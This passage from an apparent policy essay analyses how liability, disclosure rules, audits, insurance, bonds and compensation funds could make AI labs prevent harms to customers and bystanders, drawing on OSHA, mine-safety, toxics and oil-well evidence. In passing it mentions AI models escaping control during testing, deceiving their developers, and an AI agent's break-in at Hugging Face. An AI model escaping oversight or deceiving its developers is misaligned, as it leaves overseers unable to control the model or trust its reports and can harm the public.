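- American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and never for a disaster that hasn't happened. Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route.
- A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely.
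- Some catastrophes may come without any smaller accident to serve as a warning.
- A lab might prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. Weil would therefore give most weight to accidents that a lab can best prevent by measures that also reduce the larger risk.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a lab cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other leading labs should pay the rest. If a lab with $50 billion caused $200 billion of harm, the others would divide the remaining $150 billion according to how risky each was. Friedman hopes they would then watch one another and share safety tools, which few labs can profit from selling.

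The plan risks moral hazard, because a lab might take less care if its rivals would share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the responsible lab had spent everything it had, so that lab would be no better off than it is today. The formula for dividing the bill seems weaker, because it would use figures such as computing power and revenue. A lab could therefore reduce its share by staying small but not by being careful. The plan also depends on someone first winning a case, and the money it could add is limited. Weil estimates that joint liability in general would raise the largest harm that victims could collect for by less than ten times.

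Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are better placed to handle small losses. Arbitration clauses don't bind a state, and one suit can cover every resident. California's law on unfair business practices allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if each overcharge broke that law, the flawed shopping agent could cost the lab up to $50 million. The state may keep most of the money, but the lab has the same reason to be careful no matter who receives it.

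Attorneys general are mostly elected, however, and they can choose their cases. Their suits against OpenAI have concentrated on children and suicide, as the attention view would predict. More than a dozen attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios, so they don't look only at harms to sympathetic individuals. But that incident also made the news. An official who waits for complaints may never hear about a harm if its victims can't connect it to AI.

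| Remedy | Victims it helps most | Victims it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | People who can identify the lab but can't prove carelessness | People with small or untraceable losses |
| Weil's punitive damages | Potential victims of catastrophes that give warning | Victims of catastrophes without warning, and of dispersed harms |
| Friedman's shared liability | Victims of a disaster that bankrupts one lab | Anyone who couldn't have won a case against that lab |
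| Suits by attorneys general | Consumers with small losses or arbitration clauses | People whose injuries attract no official interest |

### How liability can discourage investigation

A lab that studies its own model's dangers may produce the evidence a victim needs to win in court. Ramakrishnan argues that this evidence can show that the model causes the harm and that the lab knew, which exposes the lab to punitive damages. A record of careful testing can also help the lab defend itself, but a company may decide that the risk outweighs the benefit. DuPont's executives reasoned this way when they put off a health study until someone sued.

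Suppose that a model will do $10 million of harm unless the lab studies the problem and then spends $1 million on fixing it. If the lab does nothing, the victims have a 5 percent chance of proving their case, so the lab expects to pay $500,000. A study would raise that chance to 50 percent. The lab would then fix the flaw, because $1 million is less than the $5 million it would otherwise expect to pay. But a lab that foresees this won't do the study, because it expects to pay only $500,000 if it does nothing. If outsiders could give the victims a 20 percent chance without the lab's help, doing nothing would have an expected cost of $2 million, and the study would be worth doing. Liability therefore discourages investigation most when only the lab can discover the harm.

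Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this worse, since evidence of causation is more dangerous to a lab when causation is all the victim has to prove. Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence for disasters a lab couldn't pay for, and gives the example of a lab with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below are based on those figures.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Lab's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
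|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the lab chooses the basic program. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the lab spends $50 million on it and avoids liability, because the basic program would cost it an expected $60 million. If courts instead require the comprehensive program, which is best for everyone, the lab chooses the basic program, spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if the required care costs less than $60 million.

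A lab that already faces ruinous damages also has little more to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that it might race ahead with a riskier model to try to earn enough to survive. Legislatures could weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by adding damages when a lab failed to look for the harm or hire independent investigators. But Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough and concludes that the law should require labs to investigate.

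### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Bystanders as well as customers can claim compensation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The directive also removes the €500 minimum for property damage claims.

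The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It omits purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. A scam victim couldn't use it to recover stolen savings, even if they could prove whose model cloned the voice used in the scam. A job applicant rejected because of a biased model couldn't claim under it either. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company such as Hugging Face. National laws may still cover these losses, but the conditions are usually harder for victims to meet.

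A second European proposal would have helped some of these people. The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered any harm that national law compensates when someone is at fault, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

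The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most cases depend on state law. The judge in the Character.AI case treated a chatbot as a product, but other courts could disagree. Even if they agree, product liability may not apply to a model that escapes while a lab is still testing it, since the lab hasn't sold it to anyone. Ramakrishnan considers this a reason to keep negligence as the main rule. But negligence seldom covers purely financial losses, so a company that spends heavily on investigating an AI agent's intrusion but finds no damage might recover nothing.

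Bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, as long as the developers publish information about how the models work. Congress has passed neither. On child safety, a Senate bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that keep minors engaged, but Axios reports that the House passed its own bill without that duty.

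The states have done more. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Another California law lets people sue companion chatbot companies for at least $1,000 per violation of its safety rules, which makes some small injuries worth suing over. California's law on catastrophic risks and New York's RAISE Act also cover models that commit serious crimes without human direction, but both leave enforcement to state officials and give victims no new right to sue.

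## What disclosure rules correct

The California and New York laws work mainly by making companies disclose facts about danger and leaving other people to respond. Disclosure changes a company's behavior only if someone learns the fact, connects it to the company and can reward or punish the company for it. Workers can quit, customers can leave, investors can sell their shares and officials can impose fines. Victims of voice cloning have no such power over a lab unless they find an ally who does.

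Disclosure can therefore protect everyone better and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose that φ, the lab's share of the cost, is 0.3 for a $10 million harm to customers and 0.05 for an equal harm to bystanders. A new law then makes the lab disclose both harms. Customers have a 50 percent chance of noticing, and if they did, the lab would lose $4 million in business, which adds 0.2 to φ. The bystanders' few advocates have a 5 percent chance of noticing and could cost the lab $1 million, which adds 0.005. The lab now has more reason to prevent both harms, but φ is 0.5 for customers and 0.055 for bystanders, so the ratio between them has risen from six to about nine.

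### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces in a year. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses the cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with $41,000 in penalties was probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first.

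Johnson found that after a press release about one workplace, inspectors recorded 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers, and fewer workers there were injured. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. That figure depends heavily on the method, since Johnson (2017), an earlier draft with the same title, put it at 40 or more.

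The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that the improvement came only where unions were strong. Workplaces in those areas improved whether or not they had a union themselves. Johnson argues that workers use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, which they can do only if they have bargaining power. Places with weak unions also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the one around the cutoff. But if Johnson is right, a press release protects only workers who have bargaining power.

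### Mine safety in financial reports

Since 2010, mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, have had to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already public, so Christensen and colleagues could test whether showing them to new readers makes a difference. They compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered owners with mines whose owners didn't file such reports.

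According to Woody in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The safety gains came with lower output per hour worked. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39 percent of its value on average, or $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion, when it disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger.

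Part of the improvement could be due to closer scrutiny of listed companies after an explosion at one company's mine killed 29 people, a few months before Congress passed the rule. Still, the study suggests that labs might respond to figures in a financial report even if the same figures were already on their websites. Investors may have reacted because they cared about miners or because a dangerous mine can lose money. If money was the reason, they would react much less to harms that a lab never has to pay for.

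### Toxic releases near rich and poor communities

The Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of American factories' toxic emissions, was meant to help communities pressure polluters. Kalnins and Dowell (2015), in *Community Characteristics and Changes in Toxic Chemical Releases*, divided US counties by income per person in 1980 into four groups with nearly equal populations. They compared air releases in the inventory's first 13 years with those in the next 13.

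| Counties by income | 1987–1999 (billion pounds) | 2000–2012 (billion pounds) | Fall (billion pounds) | Fall (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 10.50 | 8.62 | 1.88 | 18 |
| Second quarter | 6.13 | 4.43 | 1.70 | 28 |
| Third quarter | 4.55 | 2.46 | 2.09 | 46 |
| Richest quarter | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.99 | 68 |

Pollution fell by nearly the same number of pounds in rich and poor counties, but Kalnins and Dowell emphasize the percentages, which show a much larger improvement in rich counties. When the researchers weighted each chemical by its danger to health, the fall was about a third larger in the poorest quarter of counties than in the richest. The poorest counties started with more than three times as much pollution, and the first cuts are usually the cheapest, so polluters there may still have faced less pressure.

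Some of the difference comes from which factories opened and closed. Among factories that operated throughout, releases fell by 46 percent in the poorest counties and 63 percent in the richest. New factories in the richest counties released about a third as much per year as the ones that had closed, while those in the poorest counties were about as dirty as the old ones. The pattern for race was different. After adjusting for income, education and urbanization, Kalnins and Dowell found somewhat larger falls in the counties with the highest share of Black residents, though the result was only marginally significant.

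These findings don't prove that disclosure caused the falls or the gap, because Kalnins and Dowell, as they acknowledge, had no comparison group without the inventory. *An environmental justice analysis of air pollution emissions in the United States* covers 1970 to 2010 and finds that richer counties generally had larger percentage falls in other kinds of air pollution too. Cleaner industries moving into rich areas could explain both patterns. *Toxic Releases and Risk Disparity* (Aoyagi and Ogunseitan, 2015) finds that in Los Angeles, ethnicity, poverty, home ownership and earlier emissions together explained only 3 to 8 percent of the variation in how releases changed.

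Changes to the reporting rules can also hurt some communities more than others. In December 2006 the government raised the thresholds below which factories were exempt from filing detailed reports. The thresholds did not mention income or race, but Miranda, Keating and Edwards (2008), in *Environmental justice implications of reduced reporting requirements of the Toxics Release Inventory*, found that low-income and minority communities lost a disproportionate share of the information.

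### What AI companies must report

AI laws use much higher thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

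New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 victims or $1 billion (law firm DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). On March 27, 2026, the governor signed amendments that adopted California's definition (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
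|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Reportable harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
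| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | State emergency office | State financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The European column applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Its deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act.

The state laws would miss the voice-cloning scams for three reasons. A $1 million loss shared by 25 victims is a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. Each call is arguably a separate incident, so even 2,000 such groups of victims, with total losses of $2 billion, might not meet the threshold. A human scammer also directs the model, so the crime doesn't qualify however large the losses are. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would normally fall outside the state laws too, because the model neither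 escaped control nor committed a listed crime. Neither law covers discrimination or a gradual loss of skills.

The European definition has no minimum number of deaths, so one suicide could be reportable if the model directly or indirectly led to it. Discrimination could also count if it breached equality law. But losses of $250 each to thousands of people may not count as "serious" harm, and a slow decline in a doctor's skills has no date on which the reporting period could begin. The code also lists four dangers for companies to assess in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

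Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 targets catastrophic risks rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. Other laws address discrimination and fraud, but most don't require labs to count the victims, so a regulator who wanted to act on a harm spread across many people would still lack those figures.

Parts of the state laws could help bystanders. Developers must give the public a way to contact them, which many AI companies have not done. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but the state office must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. Developers must list the languages their models support but do not have to say how well the safeguards work in each. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. An employee who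 reported that a filter misreads African American English would have to rely on another law for protection.

Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and New York will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2028. Journalists, unions and investors therefore can't play the role they played in workplace and mine safety unless officials share the information. The federal government may also try to block both disclosure laws. DWT considers them likely targets of an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI rules.

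### Outside auditors

Six companies have promised outside audits without a law requiring them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

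The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), though Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have gone further and required outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

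An auditor can make a lab's figures more believable, but that helps bystanders only if the audit covers harms to them. If auditors check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, a lab whose framework leaves out discrimination can pass without testing for it. The labs also hire the auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor and requiring the audit to include a sample of closed complaints from people who aren't customers.

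### A disclosure designed against the bias

A better rule would require labs to report their effort and incidents by harm bearer, meaning the group harmed. The figures below are invented.

| Harm bearer | Safety staff | Safety computing | Incidents | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 20% | 25% | 40 | 90% |
| Customers and users | 45% | 35% | 900 | 70% |
| Bystanders | 10% | 5% | 600 | 30% |
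| Several of these groups | 25% | 35% | 200 | 60% |

In this example, bystanders suffer about a third of the incidents, but a tenth of the staff work specifically for them. Unequal staffing alone doesn't prove bias, but the low share of fixes gives a regulator a reason to ask the lab what it would cost to fix the rest.

To catch dispersed harms, the rule would add up losses with the same cause over a year instead of judging each incident separately. With a threshold of $10 million a year, 250 scams of $40,000 each that used the same model would be reportable. The lab would rarely know what victims had lost, so it would also need to report how many accounts it had closed for fraud, and the police would have to share their complaint data.

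Evidence from workplaces suggests that someone must also be responsible for reading the results. A state could pay a public advocate to review the bystander figures and give the advocate the power to demand answers. Researchers with access to usage data could also check figures such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. One model for this access is the European law that lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

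Chakravorti's proposed Public Risk Statement would explain in prose what a table can't, describing what has worked, including who checks an AI system's output and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. But only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the company's duty to those people.

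Chakravorti argues that investors should want the statement too, because harm to others may eventually cost them money. That argument could persuade a company to publish the statement, but cost to investors would be a poor rule for deciding what to include, because the harms that will never cost investors money are the ones that other people most need to read about.

### Cost, privacy and gaming

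Sorting incidents by victim would take staff time, some of which might otherwise go to preventing harm. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the new reports cost $2 million a year, a company just above that threshold would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on them. A smaller developer could publish only incident counts.

Protecting users' privacy can hide the people a disclosure rule is meant to help. Chatbot conversations contain medical and family secrets, so researchers should analyze them on a secure system and take away only totals. Such systems often suppress small counts so that no one can identify a person. Suppose that 12 of the 4,000 users who write in a rare language show signs of a crisis. Their rate is 0.3 percent, twice the rate OpenAI reported for suicidal planning among all its users, but a rule that suppresses counts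 below 20 would leave them out of the results. Combining data from several years or similar languages would reveal the problem at less risk to each person. Labs also rarely know a user's race or income, and requiring them to collect that information would create a new risk.

Labs could also game the table by listing work they do for customers as work for bystanders. The toxics inventory had a similar problem because factories report their own emissions, and Aoyagi and Ogunseitan note that many of the reported reductions in the early 1990s came from changes in paperwork. The separate row for work that protects several groups reduces the temptation to mislabel projects, and auditors could check a random sample of them.

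### Evidence for lawsuits

Whatever a lab publishes about harm to bystanders could help those bystanders sue. But a rule that makes labs disclose only what they know gives them a reason to know less, as liability does. To avoid this, the rule would also have to require a minimum amount of testing, such as yearly tests of every safeguard in each language the lab lists as supported.

Confidential reporting, as in California and New York, makes labs less afraid to be frank, but it also keeps the facts from victims. American railroads must report accidents to the government, but federal law bars people from using those reports in lawsuits over the same accidents. Victims can still prove their case with other evidence, though this is easier after a train crash than after a scam that leaves no sign of which model the scammer used. For AI, a narrower protection would suit bystanders better. Courts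 could refuse to treat a lab's published totals as proof of fault, while victims kept the right to demand the records behind them.

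## What insurance corrects

A lawsuit may not cost a lab anything for years, but liability insurance can make the lab pay for the risk now. The insurer agrees to cover any damages victims win and charges a yearly premium based on what it expects to pay. A lab that makes its models safer can save money at the next renewal, even if its models would never have caused an accident.

Trout lists other ways insurers can influence their customers. They can make the customer pay the first part of each loss, inspect its operations, refuse cover until it takes certain precautions, or pay for safety research. Car insurers fund the institute that measured how tall hoods endanger pedestrians, and they have good reason to, since they pay when their customers' cars hit someone.

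Moral hazard weakens these corrections, because a lab that no longer pays for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a lab with $1 billion in assets faces the accident curve used earlier and could cause $2 billion of harm, and every victim would sue and win. The law then requires the lab to insure the full $2 billion.

| | Lab's spending on care | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $4.6 million | $2 million |
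| Premium falls by as much as the expected harm | $5.3 million | $1 million |
| Premium falls by a quarter as much | $3.9 million | $4 million |
| Premium ignores the lab's care | nothing | $200 million |

If θ is the fraction of any fall in expected harm that the insurer passes on as a lower premium, the insured lab minimizes x + θ·p(x)·H. Without insurance it minimizes x + p(x)·A, where A is its assets. So insurance makes the lab more careful only if θ is greater than A/H, the share of the harm that the lab's assets could cover. In this example the insurer has to notice and reward at least half of the improvement. Premiums alone can't make a lab more careful if its assets could cover the whole harm.

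The lab wouldn't choose to buy this policy either. Even at a fair price, it would pay $6.3 million for care and the premium, compared with $5.6 million for care and expected damages if it stayed uninsured. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

### Harms that nobody claims for

Insurance leaves out the same harms as liability, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay rather than on the total harm. In the earlier example of the flawed shopping agent, users lose $5 million but claim only $50,000. An insurer that knew everything about the flaw would still charge about $50,000 to cover it, plus overheads, so the $200,000 safeguard would remain a bad investment for the lab. For the 25 victims of the voice-cloning scam, the premium would be close to zero, because the insurer doesn't expect any of them to find the lab and win a claim.

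Insurance could even make them worse. An insurer saves as much by defeating a claim as by preventing an injury, and a stricter arbitration clause may be cheaper to arrange than a safer model. Many professional and cyber policies also cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so this year's insurer has little reason to worry about slow harms, such as a loss of skills that might lead to lawsuits in 2040.

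Bystanders may still benefit by accident. If an insurer worried about cyberattacks required a lab to verify its customers' identities, the lab might also catch some scammers. But the insurer would drop the requirement if it stopped reducing cyberattack claims.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The best evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm comes from oil and gas drilling. A well that no longer produces can leak into groundwater until someone plugs it. Small drillers in Texas often went out of business before plugging their wells, leaving these "orphan" wells to the state. A 2001 law made every driller post a bond or other financial guarantee to pay for cleanup if the driller failed to do it. The companies that sell these bonds charge more to drillers with few assets or a bad record.

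Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law's staggered start to measure its effects. Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state had long since assigned the renewal months. Boomhower could therefore compare drillers that already had bonds with similar drillers that didn't yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price.

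Many of the smallest drillers left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of drillers of each size that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Drillers by size | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
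| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Departing drillers left about 16 orphan wells a month before the law and about 3 afterward. Allowing for how many leases each driller had, the rate fell by 65 percent. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25 percent. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for departures because they compare the years before and after the law passed, rather than drillers with and without bonds. But Texas's other rule changes at the time were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to explain the declines.

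Only part of the improvement came from drillers becoming more careful. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market, so production moved to larger companies that followed the rules. The largest drillers' violations hardly changed. A similar rule for AI might remove reckless startups and do little to change the leading labs. It might also remove some careful startups, since the price of a bond has to cover the seller's overheads as well as the expected damage.

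The bonds worked partly because nobody had to prove an injury. A well stays in one place under a known driller's license, and the state can see whether anyone has plugged it. Boomhower puts the damage from an orphan well at roughly $120,000, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater and less than $9,000 is the cost of plugging it. The estimate rests on strong assumptions, but it suggests that most of the benefit goes to neighbors who might never have connected bad water to a particular well. A law could similarly make an AI lab forfeit a bond if it failed to do something easy to check, such as fixing a reported flaw within 90 days.

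Texas's later experience shows how companies can avoid such a rule. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had nearly 8,900 orphan wells. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reported that the cost of plugging and cleaning them up had reached a record $202 million a year later. Companies often sell aging wells to smaller ones. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a four-state study by Boomhower and two colleagues, which found that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than wells that had not. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and the University of Michigan's Ford School, where one of the researchers works, notes that the guarantees states require are often too low to make companies plug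 their wells. A lab could likewise hand a risky product to a thinly funded partner that the insurance rules didn't cover.

### When insurance would make labs safer

Trout's test for whether insurance reduces harm has two steps. The first is to ask whether something, such as limited assets, a race with competitors or overconfidence, makes companies less careful than they should be. If nothing does, insurance can only add moral hazard. The second is to ask whether insurers could realistically overcome that moral hazard, which depends on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and how much insurers compete.

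Trout considers insurance most promising for AI catastrophes that harm third parties. The pressures against taking care are strongest there, and a few large policies would justify the cost of close inspection. The model is the nuclear industry, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

Trout warns against requiring many companies to buy, say, $100 million of cover for AI harms of all kinds. Insurers would compete for customers by underpricing, wait to learn the true risk from losses, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The biggest companies would insure themselves through pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only company they cover. A captive has no independent reason to question its owner's decisions.

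Trout's alternative is a mandate with three features:

- It would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models, and only to named catastrophic risks.
- It would require cover of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure.
- It would rule out pure captives and insurers with weak finances.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.5 percent or less. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the labs didn't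 form one.

In a mutual, as under Friedman's plan for shared liability, the labs would have a reason to watch one another. They could lend engineers to the mutual, and any safety research it paid for would benefit all its members. Without competitors, it wouldn't lose a customer after paying to make that customer safer. But the labs would own the body that set their safety standards. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so a single insurer could limit its payouts by keeping industry standards low. Trout recognizes this danger and considers strict liability a better match for insurance.

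The proposal would do almost nothing for small, dispersed harms. Trout thinks insurance can do little to reduce small, frequent accidents, mainly because customers and ordinary liability already give companies reason to prevent them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the scam victims, who aren't customers and can't sue. Trout's test takes existing liability law as given, so it doesn't count the victims' inability to sue as a problem for insurance to solve. A narrow mandate could leave these victims slightly worse off if a lab moved engineers from fraud prevention to the risks its insurer was inspecting.

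### The record of cyber insurance

Many people once expected cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, to make companies more secure. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar, argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that it mostly didn't, and that AI insurance is likely to disappoint in the same way.

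EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) explains why the task was hard. Insurers had little reliable data on past losses, and threats changed too fast for old data to be much use. Judging a company's security took technical expertise and intrusive access to its systems. Competition makes this worse because an insurer that demands an expensive inspection may lose the customer to one that sends a short questionnaire. These conditions correspond to a low θ in the earlier example.

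Insurers can also make it harder to learn from an accident. In an earlier paper with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff described how insurers steer customers to lawyers after a breach. To keep evidence out of court, the lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report, so neither the company nor its insurer finds out exactly what went wrong. A lab that handled a failure this way would also leave outside victims with less evidence.

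Cyber insurance improved with experience. According to EconoFact, insurers gathered more data and gave better advice as attacks multiplied, and regulators became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline. Insurers could learn from frequent AI failures in the same way if the victims file claims, but they can't learn this way from catastrophes, because the aim is to prevent even the first one.

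Like nuclear operators, the leading labs are few enough that one insurer could inspect them all. But nuclear engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands the newest AI models, whose dangers can change within months. Cyber insurance is therefore a better guide than nuclear insurance to whether an insurer could set an accurate premium, even if Trout is right about who should sell the policy.

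### The market for AI cover in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

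Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers dislike harms that one flaw spreads across many people, because they depend on most customers not having losses in the same year. A human inspector's mistake may let one bad product leave the factory, but a faulty AI vision system can pass an entire production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims at once.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. A large business that loses its cover may become more careful because it has to pay for its own mistakes. A small one may have too little money to pay, in which case the person it injured bears the loss.

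New policies written for AI are filling part of the gap. EconoFact describes most of them as limited, often covering risks that older policies may already have covered. The largest labs can't buy as much insurance as they want, and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That avoids moral hazard because their own money is at stake, but no outsider inspects them or prices the risk.

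*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes four policies to build a strong American market for AI insurance, so that insurance speeds up AI adoption rather than holding it back. Businesses may well buy more AI if they can insure against its mistakes. But a market could speed up adoption by protecting customers while doing little for bystanders, so its growth wouldn't show that labs were preventing more harm.

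Anthropic's S-1 filing shows that a leading lab's risks already exceed its insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay for all of the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The company also disclosed that some of its promises to indemnify others have no upper limit. It warned that a catastrophe could harm the public and cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

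The warning about capacity is plausible. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe, but that money also has to back their policies for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. If a lab and its insurers ran out of money, victims or taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss. A lab that expects the government to rescue it or compensate its victims has less reason to be careful. The government could charge for this protection in advance, but Trout notes that the American programs for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge roughly flat rates, which don't reward care.

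### A fund for people who can't sue

A compensation fund could reach victims whom insurance misses. Labs would pay a levy into the fund, and victims would apply to it instead of suing a lab. A woman who wired her savings to a scammer would have to show her loss and good reason to believe that AI had produced the scammer's voice. She would not have to show whose model it was. The fund could also pay the same amount for the same injury, whatever the victim earned, which would avoid the unequal awards that courts make for lost earnings.

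National compensation funds are weak at preventing harm. Trout argues that they create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and cites the American oil spill fund. It gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one. Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

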